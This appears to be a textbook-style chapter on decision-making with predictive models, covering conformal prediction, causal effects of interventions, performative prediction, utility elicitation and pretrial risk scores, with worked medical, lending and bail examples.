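Manski argues that no rule is provably the best. Decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated actions, but the choice among the remaining actions can only be reasonable. He favours minimax regret and objects to the habit of accepting one hypothesis and acting as if it were true. Medical trials, for example, conventionally allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting one, regardless of how much harm each error does. Regret, by contrast, multiplies the chance of each error by its harm.

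Minimax regret can also recommend dividing patients between treatments. If the hospital treats a randomly chosen fifth of these patients, its worst average regret falls from 0.20 to 0.16, because it can no longer make the wrong choice for every patient. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. But patients with identical records then get different care, which the hospital would have to justify to them.

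### Prediction sets

A program that distinguishes several diseases needs a set of possible outcomes rather than a range for one probability. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into such a set, which contains the true outcome with a chosen probability even if the model's own probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for what a chest X-ray shows, and a hospital has 99 past X-rays with known diagnoses. Each past X-ray gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. If a new X-ray is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores. If that old score is 0.85, the set of diagnoses for the new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

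In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of decision-maker should want prediction sets. They considered someone who cares about *value at risk*, since calibrated probabilities already serve someone who maximises expected utility. An action's value at risk is the highest utility it reaches with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is a small chance of falling short. Their X-ray experiment used these utilities.

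| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For a patient with probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for COVID-19, 0.06 for pneumonia and 0.04 for lung opacity, taking no action has the highest expected utility, at 7.04, compared with 5.22 for ordering more tests. But with α at 0.1, taking no action guarantees a utility of 0, while ordering more tests guarantees 4. The prediction set, which contains normal and COVID-19, also leads to ordering more tests, because that action has the best worst case within the set. This *max-min* choice is the maximin rule applied only to outcomes in the set.

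Kiyani and colleagues proved that the match is general. Their argument starts with the policy that has the highest average guaranteed utility, subject to the guarantee holding with probability 1 − α. For each patient, the outcomes in which the policy's action delivers at least the guaranteed utility form a set. These sets contain the true outcome with probability 1 − α, and a max-min choice from them guarantees at least as much utility as the original policy. This decision-maker therefore loses no guaranteed utility by using well-designed sets instead of full probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that any set with enough coverage gives a valid guarantee, but only the best set gives the highest one.

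### Risk-Averse Calibration

The theorem assumes known probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, works with a model's estimates and a separate set of past cases.

1. For each patient and each level of certainty *t*, it finds the action with the highest utility that the model expects to reach with probability *t*. For the patient above, no action guarantees 10 at a certainty of 0.7, and more tests guarantee 4 at any higher level.
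2. It chooses *t* for each patient by maximising the guaranteed utility plus β × *t*, where β is a reward for certainty that is the same for everyone. This patient gets more tests once β exceeds 20.
3. It puts into the patient's set every outcome in which the chosen action delivers the guaranteed utility.
4. It sets β to the lowest value at which the sets contain the true outcome in a share 1 − α of cases. The new patient counts as one of those cases, and the algorithm tries each possible diagnosis in turn.
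5. It makes the max-min choice from the resulting set.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public collection of chest X-rays, using 70 percent to train an image classifier, 10 percent for calibration and the rest for testing. For comparison, they calibrated the same classifier and chose the action with the highest expected utility. That approach took no action in over 60 percent of COVID-19 cases. With α at 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration cut that share to below 10 percent, and average utility fell by less than 5 percent. The algorithm also guaranteed more utility than three other conformal methods at every α they tried.

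Caution reduced average utility more in a test on film recommendations. The utility of recommending a film was the viewer's rating, from 1 to 5, minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. With α at 0.05, the algorithm made 75 percent fewer recommendations of films rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15 percent.

The X-ray result depends heavily on the utility table. For a patient who has either COVID-19 or nothing, missing a case scores 8 points lower than testing, and a needless test scores 6 points lower than no action. Maximising expected utility therefore means doing nothing whenever the probability of COVID-19 is below 43 percent. If a missed case had a utility of −50 instead of 0, that threshold would drop to about 9 percent. A hospital alarmed by the 60 percent figure may therefore need to change its utilities more than its decision rule. Kiyani and colleagues leave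 the effect of wrong utilities to future work.

### Limits of the guarantee

Value at risk ignores how bad the unlikely outcomes are. For a patient with a 0.04 probability of sepsis and α at 0.05, waiting has a value at risk of 0, so the rule is to wait even if a missed case is 9,000 times as bad as a needless treatment. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead uses *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst share α of cases. Under the 9-to-1 table, this average is 7.2 for waiting and 1 for treating, so the patient is treated. The same rule treats anyone with a probability above about 0.006, which means accepting almost 180 needless treatments per case of sepsis at the cut-off. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) uses expected loss and chooses the action that minimises it under the least favourable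 probabilities consistent with the set's coverage.

The guarantee also holds only on average over patients. Step 2 gives up certainty where keeping it would reduce utility the most, so a 90 percent guarantee could mean 100 percent for two thirds of patients and 70 percent for the others. The failures might be concentrated among the patients sent home. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. Under this requirement, some patients get larger sets or a default action, and a policy built from sets may no longer be the best available.

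Above all, the new case and the calibration cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Distribution shift and missing outcomes both break this condition. Suppose the lender calibrates its sets on approved applicants, with 95 percent coverage, and then starts lending to everyone. The guarantee applies only to the 60 percent of applicants it would have approved before, so overall coverage could be as low as 57 percent. With conformal prediction, the lender doesn't have to trust the model's probabilities, but it still has to make an assumption about the applicants it turned away.

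Kiyani and colleagues also assume that the action doesn't change the outcome being predicted. That holds for a diagnosis, since quarantining a patient doesn't change what an X-ray showed. It fails if the outcome is whether the patient recovers, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) constructs a separate prediction set for each action.

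## Predicting what an action will change

The sepsis table is based on the assumption that treatment works, so the program needs only the probability of sepsis. Raji and colleagues give the simpler example of an umbrella. Everyone knows umbrellas keep off the rain, so a weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. For many other decisions, nobody knows how much the action helps, or it helps some people much more than others.

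Suppose a hospital can offer nursing visits to one of two patients who are about to go home.

| | Risk of readmission without visits | Risk with visits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Patient B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Ranking by risk picks A, and ranking by benefit picks B. With 100 patients of each kind and 100 places, the first ranking prevents about 5 readmissions and the second about 20. The *intervention effect* is the difference that an action makes to an outcome. If Y(1) is the outcome with the visits and Y(0) the outcome without them, the average effect for patients with record *x* is

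effect(*x*) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = *x*]

This is −0.05 for A and −0.20 for B. It is hard to estimate because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient.

A hospital may still choose A because it wants to protect the people at greatest risk. Many agencies that house homeless people rank them this way, using a vulnerability score. Raji and colleagues accept that this ranking reflects an important value, but they want organisations to choose it openly instead of inheriting it from whatever tool they adopt.

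Developers train most deployed models on past patients, some of whom received help, so the models estimate neither column of risks. If the hospital used to visit 90 percent of patients like B, those patients have a readmission rate of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12 in its records. A model trained on those records rates B as low-risk. If the hospital then stops the visits because B seems safe, B's risk rises to 0.30.

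### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers came close to this mistake. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight.

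Another program learned readable rules from the data, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low.

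The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, for example by removing that feature. But they didn't know what other similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died. They trained a model more flexible than logistic regression that still lets a doctor inspect each feature's contribution. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The new model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed, one for chronic lung disease and one for a history of chest pain.

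Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A doctor who finds it by inspecting the model and raises the weight on asthma still has to guess by how much, since the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

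### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related distinction. Expected utility requires the probability of each outcome given an action, and "given" can mean two things. *Evidential decision theory* uses the average utility among those who take the action, E(U | A = *a*). *Causal decision theory* uses the average utility that would follow if an outside intervention set the action to *a*, E(U(*a*)).

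*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines both with *structural equations*, which calculate each variable from its causes and a random term. To find the effect of an action, one replaces the equation that normally determines the action with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

In the standard imaginary example, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, so the evidential average may favour not smoking. Deleting the equation for smoking breaks its link with the lesion, so the causal average favours smoking. Hospital records have the same structure if sicker patients get more intensive care. Patients who receive it may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps every one of them.

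Sjölander compares the theories by asking which one a policymaker should want a whole population to follow. If people's estimates are correct, and the theory affects them only through the actions it recommends, causal theory does at least as well as evidential theory. Having each person act on how an intervention would affect them, rather than on its average effect in the population, does at least as well as either theory. For example, if smoking is good for 60 percent of people and bad for the rest, everyone should smoke under causal theory as Sjölander defines it, including those it harms.

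The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem. Box 1 contains a large sum *z* if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Box 2 always contains a small sum *x*. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place, while evidential theory recommends taking only Box 1 if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor expects a player to take both boxes if the player follows causal theory rather than evidential theory. Following causal theory gains *x* and loses *z*Δ on average, so it does better only if Δ < *x*/*z*. If *x* is $1,000 and *z* is $1 million, evidential theory does better once Δ exceeds 0.001.

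Sjölander notes that the theories disagree mainly in such "exotic" problems. They should rarely disagree about an ordinary automated system. A sepsis program chooses from the record alone, so its choice adds no information about the patient beyond what the record contains. A doctor also sees the patient, so the doctor's choice reveals more than the record does. Treating the doctor's past choices as if they were the program's is a statistical mistake under either theory. The dispute matters more when people predict what a system will do, as loan applicants may when they learn a lender's rule. Even then, the lender can compare whole policies by their effects, including how applicants respond to each.

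### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

An accurate prediction can still change very little. In 2012, Wisconsin launched a system that used over 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students whose graduation outcomes were known. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80, and nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 percent of the high-risk group.

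The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design* to test whether the labels helped. The system labeled students high-risk if their score, after a small adjustment for error, was below 0.785. Students just above and below that cutoff are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the label's effect.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
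|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The study therefore found no clear benefit, but it did not rule one out. An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. The estimates also apply only to students near the cutoffs, and students at much higher risk might gain more or less.

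An earlier randomised trial of such systems covered about 38,000 students at 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low grades were no less common.

Raji and colleagues' framework helps to locate where such a system fails. It follows a case through four steps:

1. A model turns the student's record into a score.
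2. A cut-off turns the score into a label.
3. A counsellor who sees the label decides what help to give.
4. The help changes the outcome, or doesn't.

These steps take place within a *policy change*, the organisation's decision about who sees the scores and what they can do in response. Telling a counsellor that a student has an 80 percent risk of dropping out cannot help the student unless the counsellor does something differently. Evaluators should therefore measure separately whether the system changes decisions and whether those decisions change outcomes.

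The Wisconsin data don't cover the third step. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a longer version of the framework, reports that the state did not prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what help students received. Without those records, nobody can tell whether schools ignored the labels or responded with help that didn't work. Better training for counsellors might fix the first problem, but the second would require more effective help.

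The individual scores may also have been unnecessary. Perdomo and colleagues argue that data about schools and districts alone would identify students just as suitable for help. They report that five schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate.

### Trials and off-policy evaluation

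That assumption can fail. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York. Their university texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

The researchers then compared ways to choose which students should get reminders if only half could. Choosing at random would achieve half of the total gain. Choosing the students with the largest estimated effects achieved about 68 percent, and the researchers' preferred method achieved about 75 percent. Choosing the students least likely to apply, who might seem to need reminders most, did very poorly.

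The best approach prioritized students with a middling chance of applying. One explanation is that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by a similar factor. If it doubles them, a 5 percent chance rises to 9.5 percent and a 95 percent chance to 97 percent, but a 50 percent chance rises to 67 percent.

The university never tried these ways of choosing. Athey and colleagues estimated their results by *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to judge another. Let *T* be 1 for people who received help and 0 for the rest, and let *p* be the probability that the experiment gave a person help. Let π be 1 for people whom the new policy would help and 0 for the rest. The estimated average outcome under the new policy is the average over everyone of

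[π × *T*/*p* + (1 − π) × (1 − *T*)/(1 − *p*)] × *Y*

The formula keeps only the people who received what the new policy would have given them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. Suppose the hospital runs a trial with 200 patients like A and 200 like B, and visits a random half of each group.

| | Readmitted with visits | Readmitted without visits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients like A | 55 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
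| Patients like B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The hospital can use one trial to compare many policies. To estimate the readmission rate if it visited only patients like B, it keeps the unvisited As and the visited Bs and counts each patient twice, which gives 2 × (60 + 10)/400 = 0.35. For visiting only patients like A, the estimate is 2 × (55 + 30)/400 = 0.425.

The method requires *overlap*, meaning that every action the new policy would take had some chance of occurring in the data. If a program always treats patients above a threshold, the data contain no untreated patients above it to learn from. If an action had a probability of only 0.01, each person who received it counts 100 times, so a few unusual outcomes can change the estimate substantially. To use ordinary medical records, the hospital also has to assume that they include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and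 the outcomes.

A trial of the deployed system avoids that assumption. The hospital can randomise individual cases, as researchers did with a pretrial risk score, or randomise which clinicians have access to the system. The second design needs more clinicians but can detect effects such as alert fatigue, which influence how a nurse treats every patient. Either design measures the system's average effect as that hospital uses it. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is easier, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

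### Predictions that change their own data

Without a trial, hospitals may rely on monitoring a model's accuracy, which can mislead them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy, so it reserves it for patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

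Suppose the two groups are equally large and everyone used to get radiotherapy. Six-month survival is 70 percent for slow-growing tumours with or without it. For fast-growing tumours, it is 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without. Under the new rule, overall survival falls from 55 to 45 percent. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients it rated as high-risk now die more often.

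Conversely, if a good alarm prompts treatment that saves the patients it flags, its risk predictions will look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. They proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Routine recalibration can therefore cause harm by lowering the scores of patients whom the alarm has been saving, since staff may then stop treating them.

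*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. Suppose 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the lender's forecast had no effect. A high forecast leads to a high interest rate, which causes more defaults, and the default rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 70 percent then produces a default rate of 74 percent. Retraining raises the forecast to 74 percent, which produces a rate of 74.8 percent, and further retraining moves both towards 75 percent.

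At 75 percent, the forecast matches the outcome it produces, and retraining returns the same model. This is a *stable point*. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ*)

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. In the lending example, the model with the lowest squared error forecasts an 83 percent chance of default, and about 77 percent of borrowers default. Its error is lower than the stable model's because its forecast raises the default rate, which harms borrowers but makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict.

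Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, from 5 points to 1 and then 0.2.

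If a model's predictions change the data too much, retraining may never settle. When a traffic app forecasts a clear road, drivers can fill it, and when the app then forecasts a jam, they can leave it empty again. A hospital that retrained the pneumonia model every year could see the same cycle, with deaths. Asthma patients would look safe and be sent home, and many would die. The next model would send them to intensive care, and they would look safe again.

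*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from several earlier rounds, instead of only the latest, makes convergence possible in more cases. But convergence is not always desirable. The radiotherapy rule is already stable, since each new round of data confirms that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model, but a developer has to measure that response to know whether this applies.

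### People who adapt to the rule

People can also change the data by altering their records to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with a credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Larger changes took more effort, and none affected whether applicants would repay. The lender's best rule anticipates these responses. If the convergence condition holds and the loss doesn't change too steeply, retraining leads to a rule that performs nearly as well as the best one.

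*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, contrasts two ways to model such behaviour. The first derives people's responses from what they want and how much money or effort each change would take. The second, performative prediction, assumes that the data shift smoothly as the model changes, so the lender doesn't have to know applicants' motives.

An applicant who pays off an expensive debt to raise a credit score may become more likely to repay a new loan, while one who closes an unused credit line is probably only gaming the score. To reward only the first kind of change, the lender needs to know which features affect repayment, and it cannot learn this from data that merely predict defaults. A small trial may not reveal how applicants will adapt either, because few people will rearrange their finances for a rule that applies to one loan in a hundred. The lender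 may see the full response only after applying the rule to everyone.

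## Where the utilities come from

Utilities have to come from people, who can answer questions about what they value or reveal it through their choices. A lender can run trials to learn how applicants respond to its rule, but it can't learn from a trial how bad a default is compared with turning away someone who would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital can't learn from its records that a missed sepsis case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

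### Asking with gambles

The lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam has a medical version called the *standard gamble*. A respondent compares living in a given state of health for certain with a gamble that brings perfect health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The utility of the state is the *p* at which the respondent finds the two equally attractive, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* used the method to value health states involving seizures in glioma, a brain tumour, based on written descriptions. The researchers preferred it to asking respondents how many days of life they would give up, because the seizures are short and intermittent.

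Suppose a missed sepsis case leaves lasting kidney damage and a needless treatment causes weeks of side effects. A respondent gives a *p* of 0.82 for the damage and 0.98 for the side effects. The losses are 0.18 and 0.02, which gives the 9-to-1 ratio. But if the second answer had been 0.99, the ratio would be 18 to 1, and the treatment threshold would fall from 0.1 to about 0.05. Few people can reliably tell a 1 percent risk of death from a 2 percent risk. A *chained* gamble reduces this problem by using kidney damage instead of death as the bad result in the question about side effects. The answer that matches 0.98 is then 0.89, and a slip to 0.90 changes the ratio only to 10 to 1.

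The standard gamble assumes that respondents weigh risks as expected utility theory requires. Many are *loss-averse*, meaning they count a loss from their starting point more heavily than an equal gain. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) therefore adjusts the answers for each participant's loss aversion. If the respondent above counted losses double, they would answer about 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 0.82 and 0.98. The ratio would hardly change, so the sepsis alarm would work much as before. But a health service comparing kidney damage with death would count the damage as little more than half as bad as it is.

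The main alternative is the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used it to value a disease that makes the skin blister, dividing each answer by 10 to get a utility. This method assumes that people value all years equally. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* explains that most people care less about distant years, which typically makes the utilities too low. For example, someone who values the state at 0.8 but discounts the future by 5 percent a year would answer about 7.6 years, which gives a utility of 0.76.

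Wording also affects the answers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatened 600 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while others read that 400 would certainly die under it, which is the same result. As *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises such studies, people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about gains and become more willing to gamble when they read about losses. An interviewer who asks about a "chance of survival" may therefore get a different utility from one who asks about a "risk of death". Asking both ways at least shows how much the utility depends on the wording.

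### Combining several attributes

Many outcomes differ in several ways at once. *Multi-attribute utility* scores each attribute separately and adds the scores:

U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *u* runs from 0 to 1, and each *w* is a weight. Suppose a transplant service gives a weight of 0.6 to years of life gained, with 10 years scoring 1, and 0.4 to time spent waiting, with 5 years scoring 1. Patient A would gain 8 years and has waited 1 year, and patient B would gain 4 years and has waited 4. Both score 0.56. If the service stretches the waiting scale to 10 years and keeps the weights, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.40, although the service's priorities haven't changed. A committee that rates the importance of waiting without being given the range therefore produces a meaningless weight.

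Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. A choice between two coin tosses can test this. The first gives either a long life in good health or a short life in bad health, and the second gives either a long life in bad health or a short life in good health. Anyone whose utilities add up must be indifferent between the two tosses, but people who would hate a long life in severe pain may not be. Health services often multiply instead, weighting each year of life by its quality, and call the total *quality-adjusted life years*.

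Researchers often estimate the weights from choices between made-up options. *You've Been Framed* did this for contraceptives and found that each percentage point of effectiveness carried 18 percent more utility when the description was negative rather than positive. Each point carried 10 percent less when the description covered three years instead of one. Users of hormonal contraception valued effectiveness nearly twice as much as users of other methods did, so an average weight might suit neither group.

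### Learning from choices

Questions about imaginary gambles can be hard to answer. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) suggests that people may find it easier to choose between two options than to name the point where the two are equally good. An analyst can also infer utilities from decisions that people have already made. If a doctor treats about half of the patients who have a 0.2 probability of sepsis, the doctor's threshold seems to be 0.2, which implies that the doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. But if the doctor thought those patients had only a 0.1 probability, the ratio is 9 to 1. The record of choices alone doesn't show which combination of beliefs and values produced them.

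Choices are also inconsistent, so analysts usually assume that people pick the better option more often as its advantage grows. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula for this:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here *r* is an option's score. When two options have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring option 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, and 88 percent when it is 2. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* uses a formula of this kind for choices between a gamble and a fixed outcome.

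Developers of language models use it to train *reward models*. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A neural network then learns to score answers so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The developers use its scores to train the language model. This lets them train for qualities that nobody can define precisely, but the result depends on the question people are asked when they compare answers. Asking which answer is more helpful produces different scores from asking which is safer.

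The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that everyone's choices come from one shared scale plus random noise. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is 0.41 higher. The gap is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60 percent slightly prefer A and 40 percent find it offensive. The formula would also give each contract the same score in the case of the three models that voted in a cycle, which would hide their disagreement. The scores are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because nobody was asked about gambles. A score of 2 need not be as good as an even chance of 1 or 3, so a system that maximises the average score may take risks that people would reject. A system that optimises hard for a flawed score can also do worse than one that optimises less.

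### Whose utility counts

The organisation that makes a decision and the person affected by it may want different things. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give each their own utility table. The utilities in one of their examples fit a treatment that can save people who are ill but has severe side effects for people who are not. Both sides get a utility of 0 if there is no treatment.

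| Utility of treating | Person is ill | Person is not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 1 | −0.5 |
| Person treated | 1 | −1 |

The decision-maker does best by treating when the probability is above 1/3, but treatment benefits the patient on average only when it is above 1/2. At 0.4, treatment gives the decision-maker an average gain of 0.1 and the patient an average loss of 0.2. Adding the two tables with equal weight gives a threshold of 0.43, but that requires comparing utilities between people, and neither table provides a basis for doing so. Wilms and Heitz use the second table mainly to compare how groups fare, and they assume that everyone in a group has the same utilities.

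Analysts do not always ask the person affected, either. The study of the blistering disease interviewed members of the UK public rather than patients. Asking the public can be justified when taxpayers pay, but people without a condition may misjudge what it is like. Many sighted people would rate blindness very low, and using their answers would make an extra year of a blind person's life count for less.

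### The pretrial risk score

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides which scores lead to which recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local groups such as courts, public defenders and prosecutors make that choice together. Their values therefore enter the system after the risks are scored.

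Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the PSA did not change how often the judge's decisions were wrong, and automatically following its recommendations tended to do worse. They were often harsher than the judge's decisions and would have imposed bail on too many people who would not have offended. But an error rate gives needless bail and a preventable crime equal weight.

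*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) varied those values in a second trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided from files alone, without a hearing, and saw the PSA for a random half of defendants. Here the judges were much harsher than the recommendations, which favoured release without bail in about 65 percent of cases. They released 18 percent of defendants when they did not see the PSA and 24 percent when they did.

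Whether those extra releases were an improvement depends on how bad a bail order is compared with a new arrest. If 15 percent of the additional people released would be arrested again, and we ignore any crimes after bail, the PSA improves the judges' decisions when a bail order is more than 0.15 times as bad as a new arrest, and worsens them when it is less. Imai and colleagues found the same general pattern. When they treated bail as worse, judges with the PSA outperformed judges alone over a wider range of the other utilities.

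They also compared both with an optimised decision tree that classifies each defendant using at most two questions. As the utility penalty for imposing bail rose, the expected utility of the judges' decisions fell much more sharply than the tree's. That comparison favours the tree, because Imai and colleagues refitted it for each set of utilities while the judges' decisions stayed the same. The tree imposed bail more often than the judges under some utilities and less often under others.

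Some of the utilities included regret about the decision not taken. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by what would happen under each decision. The losses below use one set of values within the range they studied.

| Type | New arrest if released | New arrest after bail | Loss from release | Loss from bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1.25 | 0.20 |
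| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 1.20 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A new arrest counts as a loss of 1 after release but 0.5 after bail, and bail itself adds 0.2. Regret adds 0.5 to the loss from bail if release would have gone well, and 0.25 to the loss from release if bail would have gone well. These values favour bail for "hopeless" defendants, who would be arrested again either way. That may be because a judge expects more blame for a crime after release, but bail does not help the victim in these cases.

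Nobody knows a defendant's type, but with these losses the two arrest rates are enough to calculate the expected loss of each decision. If 40 percent of similar people would be arrested after release and 30 percent after bail, the expected losses are 0.575 for release and 0.65 for bail. Without the regret, they are 0.40 and 0.35, so the recommendation changes from release to bail.

### Counting what would have happened

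A *counterfactual utility* values an outcome partly by what would have happened under another action. It can count the death of a treated patient who would have recovered without treatment as worse than the death of an untreated patient whom treatment would have saved. An ordinary utility gives the same value to any two deaths that follow the same treatment. Supporters of counterfactual utilities often link them to the maxim "first, do no harm".

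Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how this can go wrong. A player must use a gun with one bullet in six chambers or switch to one with one bullet in seven chambers. If the two results are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that switching saves a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance that it kills one who would have lived. If a life saved counts as 1 and a death caused as −2, switching has an expected utility of −4/42, so by this calculation the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

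Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in a bail decision. If bail prevented a new arrest for 14 percent of defendants and caused one for 12 percent, a court that gives more weight to harm the state inflicts might reasonably refuse to impose it.

Another objection is that avoiding counterfactual harm can produce a preference cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

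- Without treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that always switched to the option more likely to help than harm could end up worse off than when it started.

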